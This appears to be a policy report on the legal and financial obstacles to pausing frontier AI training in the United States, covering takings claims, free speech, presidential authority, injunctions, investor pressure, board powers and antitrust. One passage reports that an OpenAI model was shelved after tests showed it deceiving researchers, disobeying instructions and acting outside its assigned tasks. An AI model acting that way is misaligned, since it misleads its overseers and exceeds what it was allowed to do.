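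Progressive Democrats are the bill's main supporters. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that they want Congress and the party's possible presidential candidates to make it a priority. Several employees of leading AI companies have also endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Some people who take the danger seriously have not endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach." Others object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The industry prefers voluntary commitments, but Casar replied that no other industry gets to set rules according to its own tolerance for risk.

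Less demanding bills have support from both parties. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee of the committee responsible, joined the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in March 2026. A Republican and a Democrat back the Kill Switch Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put their names to a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which opens with a part on governing frontier AI. The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act would only require a federal agency to publish voluntary guidelines on AI agents, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Casar thinks some Republicans might support a narrow ban on recursive self-improvement.

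Private ownership explains only part of this resistance. The Associated Press reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have all asked for more government oversight than Trump wants. Trump's main argument is that America must beat China, and he could make it just as well if the government owned the companies. But an executive who welcomes oversight may still fight a law that stops the next model. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) warned that industry opposition might block even the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would require testing but not limit what companies train.

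## Lawsuits and the cost of compensating owners

Companies that could not persuade Congress to block a limit on AI training would probably challenge it in court. They could claim that the government had taken their property without paying, that it had restricted their speech, or that the official who issued the order had no authority to do so. A property claim would mostly affect how much the restriction costs the government. Under the Tucker Act of 1887, owners sue the federal government for money, and the restriction normally stays in force during the lawsuit. A company that won a speech or authority claim could get the restriction lifted.

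### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Courts apply this rule most strictly when the government takes the property itself. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it made them hand over to keep prices up, just as it would have to pay for land. In one year, that part was 47 percent. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a proposal for the government to take half the stock of the leading AI companies. Sanders called it a one-time tax, but that label would probably not protect the plan in court, because the government would end up owning the shares.

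When the government only restricts how owners use their property, courts usually follow *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). They weigh how much value the owner lost, how far the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind the investment, and how closely the rule resembles a seizure. In that case, New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower of more than 50 stories above the terminal. The owner lost, partly because the terminal could keep earning money as before.

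The main exception comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots when the state banned building on them. The trial court found that the ban left the lots worthless. The Supreme Court held that the government must compensate the owner when a rule removes all economic value from land, unless older property law already forbade the use. But the court added that owners of goods should expect less protection, because government has always regulated commerce closely and a new rule might make their goods worthless without any payment.

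AI companies would find the alcohol cases the hardest to answer. Kansas banned making and selling alcohol in 1881, with exceptions such as medical use. Peter Mugler kept brewing in Salina, and a court fined him $100. His brewery was worth about $10,000, but no more than $2,500 for any other purpose. He appealed, arguing that the state had taken his property. Large brewing companies paid for the appeal, according to a summary of *Mugler v. Kansas*. A federal judge had accepted the same argument from another Kansas brewer a year earlier, according to Oxford University Press' *State of Kansas v. Walruff*, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Mugler eight to one in *Mugler v. Kansas* in 1887. The Court reasoned that he still owned the building but had no right to use it in a way the legislature had validly found harmful to the public.

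Congress went further in November 1918, when it banned the sale of liquor for drinking until the army had demobilized. A Kentucky distiller complained that it had paid tax on whisky it could no longer sell. Its lawyers wrote that if this was not a taking, "the English language has lost its meaning." The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries & Warehouse Co* (1919). The government had not appropriated the whisky, and the distiller could still export it or sell it for other uses. Congress had also given owners seven months and nine days to sell existing stock. Some of the whisky was too young to sell well in that time, but the court attributed this to the nature of whisky. Three weeks later, in *Jacob Ruppert v. Caffey* (1920), the court upheld an extension of the ban to weak beer.

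In 1958 the Supreme Court denied compensation to the owners of gold mines that the War Production Board had closed in 1942, because the government had never taken possession of the mines. The government did have to pay a coal company whose mine it had seized in 1943 to avert a strike. A government can therefore often avoid paying if it forbids an activity and leaves the property with its owner.

### A moratorium, a permanent ban and an order to destroy model weights

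A developer would first have to show that it had lost property. Chips and buildings plainly qualify. Model weights probably do too, according to *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026). Weights are produced by a mathematical process, so they lack the human author that copyright requires, but a company can protect them as trade secrets. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment. The hope of training a better model next year is much less likely to count as property.

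| Question for the court | Moratorium on large training runs | Permanent ban on them | Order to destroy weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the government seize anything? | No | No | No, unless it keeps a copy |
| Did the property lose all its value? | No, because its use returns | Unlikely while existing models sell | Yes for the weights, no for the company |
| Did the law stop a harmful use? | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably, if the model is dangerous |
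| How strong is the *Penn Central* claim? | Weak | Moderate | Strongest |

A moratorium is the least likely of these measures to require compensation. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, because land keeps some value if the owner can build on it later. An AI developer would argue that chips lose value faster than land and that a data center built for one generation of models may be nearly obsolete in three years. That argument would help its *Penn Central* claim, but the developer could reduce its loss by renting out the chips for other work.

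A permanent ban would take away more expected profit, and the companies and the government would argue over what investors could reasonably expect. Companies could point out that the Trump administration encouraged them to build data centers and that the president's June 2026 order rejected licensing. The government could answer that the companies themselves had warned of catastrophe and asked for regulation, and that anyone who bought shares after September 2026 could have read the Sanders-Casar bill. Both arguments are plausible, though a warning would probably count against the owners, as it did in Germany.

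The companies could also argue that the alcohol cases do not apply, because states had regulated liquor heavily for generations before they banned it, whereas frontier AI is new and mostly unregulated. In *Lucas* the court said that a legislature cannot avoid paying compensation simply by declaring a use harmful, at least when land loses all its value. *Mugler* is still good law, but it may protect the government less than it once did.

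Whether the government would have to compensate a developer is hardest to predict when it orders the developer to destroy weights. In 1928 the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down infected cedar trees, without paying for them, to save nearby apple orchards. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld a Maryland law that banned devices for firing guns faster, including those people already owned. The court held that Maryland owed the owners nothing because they did not have to give the devices to the state or to anyone else. On this reasoning, to avoid owing compensation, the government should order a developer to delete a dangerous model and should not keep a copy for research. If it kept one, the developer could argue that the government had taken its property for its own use, as with the raisins.

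Companies can also sue over rules that force them to publish information, because a trade secret is worthless once it is public. A federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients partly for this reason. Musser thinks AI companies are especially likely to bring such claims. xAI has already sued over a California law that requires developers to describe their training data. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that the required summaries would reveal any secret, and xAI appealed. Congress could avoid most of the risk by having companies report to regulators in confidence. Musser also recommends an arbitration process for valuing any secrets that become public, since the Supreme Court accepted one for pesticide companies.

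### How much the government might owe

Anthropic's first day on the stock market gives a rough idea of the sums involved. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company sold shares at $83 each and that they closed at $97.17, for a market value of about $1.75 trillion. That implies about 18 billion shares, worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price.

Suppose a law limiting training cut that value by 40 percent, costing the owners $600 billion. Suppose $200 billion of that loss came from one unreleased model whose weights the law required Anthropic to destroy. The remaining $400 billion would come from larger models that it could no longer train.

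| How a court might see the law | What the government would owe |
|---|---|
| A ban on a harmful use, as in *Mugler* | Nothing |
| A regulation that leaves the company 60 percent of its value | Probably nothing |
| A taking of the one model's weights | $200 billion |
| A seizure of property that held all the lost value | $600 billion |

Whether a court awards compensation depends largely on which property it compares with the loss. If it considers the whole company, Anthropic's loss is 40 percent, and courts have refused compensation for much larger losses. In 1915 the Supreme Court let Los Angeles close a brickyard whose owner said the land would fall in value from $800,000 to $60,000. If the court considers only the weights, the loss is total. In *Penn Central* the justices considered the whole terminal site and refused to treat the air above it as separate property. That precedent favors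 the government, but weights are easier to separate from a company than air is from a building.

A law that only limits training is unlikely to lead to the outcome in the last row of the table. Even when the government seizes property, it normally pays the property's market value, not the profits the owner hoped to earn from it. The government would owe close to the full $600 billion only if it took over the business or if a court accepted that the weights held nearly all the lost value.

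Share prices are also a poor measure of what a law costs owners. Anthropic's market value fell by about $260 billion between midday and the close on its first day of trading, although no new law had been passed. A court would have to separate the law's effect from ordinary swings and from any fall caused by the danger that led Congress to act.

Even a small chance of losing would worry a government. With a 5 percent risk of owing one company $600 billion, the expected cost would be $30 billion. The full amount would be roughly 200 times what Germany paid its utilities for the nuclear exit. Officials who feared having to pay that much might weaken the law even if their lawyers told them they would probably win.

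### Foreign investors and treaties

Foreign shareholders may have another way to claim compensation. In American courts, a company normally sues for its own losses, and its shareholders cannot sue separately over the fall in the value of their shares. Many investment treaties let foreign shareholders bring such claims before international arbitrators, who do not apply *Penn Central* or *Mugler*.

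The United States has about 40 such treaties, along with trade agreements that contain similar promises, but they leave out many of the largest foreign investors in AI. The country has no investment treaty with Japan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. Its trade agreement with Singapore does protect investors, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, has invested in Anthropic. An investor from a country without such an agreement might try to hold its shares through a company in a country that has one, though American treaties generally let the government refuse protection to companies with no real business in the treaty country.

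The American government has a strong record in these cases. When California banned the gasoline additive MTBE, the Canadian company Methanex, which made an ingredient of MTBE, claimed $970 million. In 2005 the arbitrators rejected the claim and ordered Methanex to pay the government's legal costs. They held that a government does not expropriate investors by regulating fairly for a public purpose, unless it has specifically promised them not to regulate. The agreement with Singapore also exempts measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security.

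A treaty claim would therefore be a fairly small risk for a general limit on training. The risk would grow if officials had attracted foreign investment with promises about future rules, or if the law treated foreign owners worse than American ones. Arbitrators under these treaties can award money but cannot order Congress to repeal a law.

### Whether training a model is speech

Courts have disagreed for thirty years about how far the First Amendment's protection of speech extends to software. Export rules in the 1990s required Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, to get a license before publishing an encryption program. He sued, and a federal district court held in 1996 that source code, the version that programmers write and read, is speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, agreed in 1999 but did not rule on object code, the version that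 computers run. The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling. In 2000 another appeals court held, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that the First Amendment protects source code but that judges should also consider what the program does.

In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey and nearby states, gave programmers less protection. It upheld the dismissal of a challenge to a New Jersey law that made it a crime to give unlicensed people computer files for printing guns. Krause (2026) wrote the opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. The panel was unanimous, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier*, by the gun control group Everytown Law, quotes the court as saying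 that the "mere possibility of expressive use" is not enough. The person sharing the code has to show that it communicates something. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, arguing that the appeals courts are now split.

Model weights look more like object code than source code. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that no human writes or can read them, so they express nobody's message. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, also describes weights as mainly instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher reach a similar conclusion, but they think the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss those in ordinary programming languages.

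The companies' best argument comes from Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. A language model represents a huge collection of human writing, and people choose what goes into that collection. In 2024 the Supreme Court said that a social media company makes protected editorial choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts, even if an algorithm does the work. Paradis sees no clear reason to treat the selection of training data differently. He also points out that the music on a compact disc is speech, even though nobody can read the marks on the disc. He concludes that a law limiting the size of language models should face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest.

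The comparison with compact discs seems weaker than the argument about editorial choice, because a disc plays back what a musician recorded, while a model produces sentences that neither its developer nor its user chose. But the argument about editorial choice does not fit a compute threshold very well either. Under such a limit, a developer could still train on any texts it liked, as long as the model and the collection were not too large. A company might reply that limiting computation is like limiting newsprint. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink because it singled out the press.

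If a court accepted that training is partly expressive, it would probably still apply intermediate scrutiny, a milder test for rules that don't target a message. The government would need an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and a restriction no broader than necessary. Preventing a catastrophe is clearly important, but the government would have more trouble showing that the threshold was well chosen, since a sparse model below it can be more capable than an ordinary one above it. The evidence would matter even more under strict scrutiny, and a court might ask why testing models was not enough.

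Rules about what a model may tell people are legally riskier. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech and that the government should not decide which answers a model may give. Courts would certainly strike down a law that prohibited models from criticizing the president. The Sanders-Casar bill's ban on systems that can deceive people has a safety purpose, but a court could see it as a rule about content. A compute threshold avoids this objection because it applies to a model regardless of its output.

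Licensing also raises the issue of prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing system with proper procedures. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a short deadline for decisions, quick review by a judge, and that the censor justify any refusal. Treating a license application as refused whenever the agency misses its deadline might be sound safety policy, but under that precedent a court would probably strike the rule down if it decided that releasing a model was speech.

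### Who has the authority to order a slowdown

A president who stopped frontier training without statutory authority would probably lose in court under *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Truman ordered the steel mills seized on April 8, 1952, because a strike threatened to cut off military supplies, and the Supreme Court ruled for the companies, six to three, on June 2. Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes in 1947.

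Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the standard guide. He wrote that a president has the most power when acting with the approval of Congress and the least when acting against its wishes. If Congress has been silent, the result depends on the circumstances. The government would say that Congress has been silent about training runs, so a president could act in an emergency. The companies would answer that Congress gave presidents specific powers over industry in the Defense Production Act and in 1953 took back the power to requisition property. That makes a seizure of data centers look much like Truman's order. An order to stop training would be a little easier to defend, but no law would authorize it either.

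If the president did rely on a statute, companies would invoke the major questions doctrine. The Supreme Court's August 2021 ruling on evictions is probably the nearest precedent for a moratorium. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had banned many evictions during the pandemic under a 1944 law that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest control. The court blocked the ban 23 days after the agency issued its latest version, saying that Congress had to speak clearly before an agency could use so broad a power. In 2022 the court relied on the doctrine again to limit the Environmental Protection Agency's power over carbon emissions.

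The government would argue that AI is different because it concerns national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the court had not applied the doctrine to national security, and judges tend to defer to presidents there. But most frontier training is commercial work by American companies on American soil, so a court could treat restrictions on it as ordinary economic regulation. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a law to create a licensing system. The Institute for Law & AI agrees that existing powers could not support a full one.

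Congress could largely remove this problem by passing a statute that grants the power to limit training and explicitly lets an agency lower the threshold. A statute that bound every developer would also avoid much of the argument over an official's motives, because it would be much harder to describe as retaliation than the Pentagon's action against Anthropic was.

### The cheapest form to defend

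The restriction that would cost the least to defend is probably an act of Congress that bars every developer from starting new training runs above a compute threshold but leaves existing models and weights with their owners. The government would not take possession of anything, companies could keep earning money from what they had already built, and the law would not depend on the content of any model's output. A period for winding down contracts would also help, as it did in the whisky case. The power to order the deletion of weights should be separate and cover only models that tests have shown to be dangerous, so that a lawsuit over one model would not threaten the whole law.

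A state-owned AI laboratory could not bring any of these lawsuits, so private ownership adds legal risk. Under current doctrine, that risk comes more from careless drafting and from presidents who act without Congress than from the duty to compensate owners. The amount of compensation depends heavily on choices the government can make before it acts.

A temporary measure costs less in compensation than a permanent one. But a company can escape a short pause without winning its case if a judge suspends the pause while the case continues.

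### How an injunction could defeat a short pause

On May 28, 2010, after an oil well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, the Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on new deepwater drilling. Companies that served the drilling rigs sued on June 7. On June 22, Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010). He required the companies to show that they would probably win the case, that they faced harm money could not repair, that this harm outweighed any harm to the government, and that an injunction would not damage the public interest.

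The department had made the moratorium easy for the companies to challenge. Its report did not explain why all deepwater drilling had to stop or how long the safety measures would take. The report suggested that outside engineers had reviewed its recommendations, but officials had added the blanket moratorium after the engineers' last review, and eight of the engineers publicly rejected it. The moratorium also applied to water deeper than 500 feet, while the draft the engineers saw had set the threshold at 1,000 feet.

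In its brief in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, the government argued that a short-term economic loss is not irreparable. AI developers challenging a pause would face the same argument, and they would probably answer that the loss of a technical lead can't be measured in money. That answer would be weaker if the pause applied to every American company, except for a company worried about competition from China. Developers would also bring a speech claim, because courts usually treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable.

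Judges do not always accept this. In September 2026 xAI failed to block a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude images of people. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge found "without hesitation" that the balance favored the state. He also held xAI's delay of almost three months in suing against the company. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticized that reasoning as a danger to everyone's free speech. A company facing a limit on training would probably sue sooner.

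Suppose Congress paused large training runs for 180 days, a judge blocked the law on day 25, and an appeals court restored it on day 145. These dates are hypothetical, though day 25 matches the drilling case. The pause would apply for only 60 days. A developer with its chips ready could complete a four-month training run while the law was blocked, and the law would expire 35 days after being restored. Since a 2025 Supreme Court ruling, federal judges have generally had to limit injunctions to the parties that sued, so every competitor would hurry to sue too.

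The government can try again after losing in court. The Interior Department issued a second drilling moratorium on July 12, 2010, with much the same effect as the first. In 2013 an appeals court ruled 2–1 that this was not contempt of court, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2013). But an oil company needed weeks to restart a well and knew that a new order was coming, while an AI developer could restart a training run within hours.

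Congress could better protect a pause from lawsuits by passing it as a statute, since judges cannot strike down a statute merely because the reasons for it were poorly explained, as they can with an agency's order. The statute could also exclude time under an injunction from the pause's length, or keep the pause in place until developers met a safety condition. Sending all challenges to one appeals court, as Congress did with the TikTok law, would shorten the dispute. The statute could also forbid the use of any model trained during an injunction if the government later won, so a company that trained one would risk spending billions of dollars on a model it might never be able to use.

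## Investors, competitors and voluntary slowing by firms

If AI companies slowed down on their own, the government would not have to pass a law or defend one in court. Two did so on a small scale in the fall of 2026, when OpenAI shelved a finished model and Anthropic put off a large training run. But both companies have taken huge sums from investors who expect fast growth, and each can quickly lose customers to the other.

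### What Anthropic's investors paid for

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 18, 2026. It had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share, but set the price at $83 after investors ordered about $400 billion of stock. The sale of about 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*). Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock at the same price. The sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, and the share price was about 41 percent higher than in a private funding round in May.

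Investors will earn a return at that price only if the company keeps growing fast. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so buyers paid about 22 times annual revenue. If the market eventually valued Anthropic like a mature technology company, at eight times revenue, its revenue would have to reach about $188 billion a year for buyers just to break even at $83 a share.

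Anthropic has also committed years in advance to pay for computing power. Its amended prospectus, filed on November 10, lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic may have to pay for some of this capacity even if it doesn't use it. As of June, its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, and many contracts let them leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic concludes in the prospectus that "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

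These bills make a long pause much harder to afford than a short one. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and only $2.4 billion on serving its customers. If it stopped training new models, it would still owe money for the chips and might not find enough customers to use them. But Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in cash before the listing, so Anthropic probably now has more than $200 billion. That would cover the next year's computing bills even if revenue fell sharply. The listing gave Anthropic many more shareholders to satisfy, but it also raised enough money for the company to survive a pause of several months.

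### The cost of waiting alone

A company that slows down while its competitors carry on loses much more than one that slows down along with them. The table below illustrates this with a company worth $1.5 trillion whose investors want a return of 10 percent a year, so $1.10 of profit next year is worth the same to them as $1 today. Waiting delays all the company's future profits, and in two of the cases it also permanently loses some of them to competitors. The shares of profit lost are invented for the example.

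| Case | Future profits lost to competitors | Fall in the company's value |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone waits six weeks | None | $16 billion |
| The company waits six weeks alone | 5 percent | $91 billion |
| Everyone waits a year | None | $136 billion |
| The company waits a year alone | 30 percent | $545 billion |

The sums are rough. They overstate the cost of waiting in one respect, because existing models would still earn money during a pause, and understate it in another, because the computing bills would continue. Even so, most of the damage in the second and fourth cases comes from competitors. Investors could probably accept a rule that held back every company for a year, but they would have good reason to object if their company stopped alone.

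AI customers seem to switch between companies. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, which was slow by its own standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slow growth partly to customers' dislike of several Anthropic models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive, although some people blame the season. Dario Amodei has also said that a company that buys too little computing power may have to send customers to its rivals.

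Founders and employees also have money at stake. Each of Anthropic's seven founders was due to keep shares worth more than $17 billion, according to ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026). A 40 percent fall in the share price would cost each of them about $7 billion. AI companies also pay many of their staff partly in shares, so a slowdown would reduce the value of shares employees have already earned. These stakes don't determine how they will behave, since several employees of leading AI companies publicly backed the Sanders-Casar bill.

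### What directors may do

American corporate law gives directors considerable room to slow development voluntarily, although people often say that directors must maximize profit, which would make such slowing close to illegal. Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large companies are incorporated, applies the business judgment rule. Judges presume that directors made an informed decision in good faith and for the good of the company, and a shareholder who sues has to disprove this.

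In a 1968 Illinois case, a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs sued because Philip Wrigley, who controlled the baseball team, refused to install lights for night games. Every other major league team sold more tickets by playing at night. Wrigley thought night games would spoil the neighborhood. The court left the decision to him.

Directors get into legal trouble when they openly give up on making money for shareholders. In 2010 a Delaware judge canceled a plan that the founders of Craigslist, a classified advertising site, had adopted to keep eBay, a minority shareholder, from gaining influence. The founders had said they wanted to protect the site's public-service culture, and the judge held that this was not a proper purpose for a business corporation. The directors of an ordinary AI company could therefore justify a pause as protecting shareholders from the harm that a disaster, lawsuits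 or a government ban would cause them. Their legal position would be weaker if they said they were sacrificing the company for humanity.

Delaware law can also penalize directors for carelessness. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, because they had no system for monitoring food safety before an outbreak that killed three people. Directors of an AI company who ignored warnings about a dangerous model might face a similar suit.

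Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors more freedom to slow down but doesn't require them to. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that they must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI." Slowing down would fit that purpose well. Shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how directors strike this balance only if they own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Any large pension fund could own enough to bring a case, but it would have to show that no sensible person would have approved the decision. Members of the public can't sue at all.

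Voting rights protect the company's leaders even better than this legal duty does. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the directors. The founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Outside investors therefore can't vote out a board that delays a model. But Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he regards as a body for good governance more than for AI safety. Slowing is therefore well protected when the founders want it, but the trustees might not be able to impose it alone.

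Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's public benefit status might make some investors pay less for its shares. Investors still paid more than the company first asked, two months after Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. Perhaps they did not expect him to slow down much. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic would not slow down alone, and that its core business plan was to have AI improve AI.

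OpenAI's formal rules are stricter. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation on terms negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. A committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. But the foundation's board and the company's board had almost the same members when the arrangement began, so the foundation may not be much of an outside check.

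OpenAI's history suggests that legal authority is not enough for a board to slow a firm down. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been candid with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and investors pressed for Altman's return. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had not been trying to slow development, but a board that did try could face the same revolt.

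### Two voluntary slowdowns

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had disobeyed instructions in tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

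OpenAI gave up some income by shelving the model, but a model that deceives its users is a bad product, and customers could sue over the damage. The company therefore had some commercial reason to make the safer choice. It could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which was only a few weeks old, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision is decent evidence that a private company will hold back a flawed model, but weak evidence about whether one would stop building better models.

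Anthropic's delay came closer to that. On November 30, less than two weeks after the listing, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of data. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

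*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The delay could therefore use up a good part of the company's lead.

The delay gave everyone else much less time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though its forecasters think this is slightly too low. The main reason the effect is so small is probably that Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, and the run can use any better methods its staff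 find by the time it starts in January.

The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland estimates that if developers kept to it while AI did more and more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures come from a model of events that have never happened, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. But it seems reasonable that the wait would matter more than delaying a training run, because it restrains the work that speeds up later progress, most of which can continue when a training run is delayed.

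### Antitrust law and a joint pause

Companies that agreed to wait together, to avoid the expense of waiting alone, could be prosecuted or sued under the Sherman Act of 1890. The act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts condemn some of these, such as agreements to fix prices or cut output, without considering any justification. A promise by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google not to train larger models for a year would look much like an agreement to cut output. A company can be fined up to $100 million, its executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can claim three times their losses.

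AI companies that agreed to slow down would defend the agreement on safety grounds, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in 1978. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce unsafe buildings. The court held that the Sherman Act does not allow the defense that competition is itself dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department also sued the big American carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled by promising not to. AI companies might get a more sympathetic hearing because they would be delaying a hazard, not a remedy as the carmakers were, but this is not assured.

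Antitrust law allows companies to slow down at the same time if each decides independently. They may also jointly ask Congress to restrain them, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961. Privately agreeing to pause is legally risky, and even discussing safety can be. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that companies that share safety information directly may break antitrust law, and recommends that they share it through a government or private intermediary.

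Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a way around this by letting the president consult an industry and approve a voluntary agreement that helps provide for the national defense. Anyone sued or prosecuted under antitrust law for carrying out the agreement then has a defense. The Institute for Law & AI thinks such agreements could cover a pause, or a set pace for increasing the size of training runs. Before an agreement takes effect, the attorney general has to find that the companies could not reasonably achieve its purpose with less harm to competition. Congress exempted section 708 from the expiry date that applies to most of the act, so the act's repeated lapses do not affect it.

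The section could also help a developer with its computing bills. If a company acted during an emergency and is sued for breach of contract, it can argue that an approved agreement was the main cause of the breach. A cloud provider would probably dispute that a pause on training prevented the developer from paying for chips, but the argument would give the developer some bargaining power.

In August 2020, during the pandemic, the government used section 708 for an agreement that let medical suppliers coordinate the production and distribution of protective equipment and medicines. Those companies were trying to supply more, and no administration has used the section to help an industry make less. An agreement on AI would also be voluntary, so a company could leave it, and it would not protect anyone from the European Union's competition law.

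Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse." Their suspicion is reasonable, because competitors allowed to discuss release dates could easily go on to discuss prices, or agree on safety standards that only they can afford. Section 708 is safer than a general exemption because federal officials supervise the talks. It also gives the companies no protection unless the president wants the agreement.

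### Company money and company requests

Technology companies and investors have spent heavily to keep AI rules weak. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. Meta set up its own political groups. ABC News reported that Elon Musk, who controls xAI, spent nearly $500 million on the 2026 midterm elections. Much of that probably had little to do with AI, but it shows how much one owner can spend on politics.

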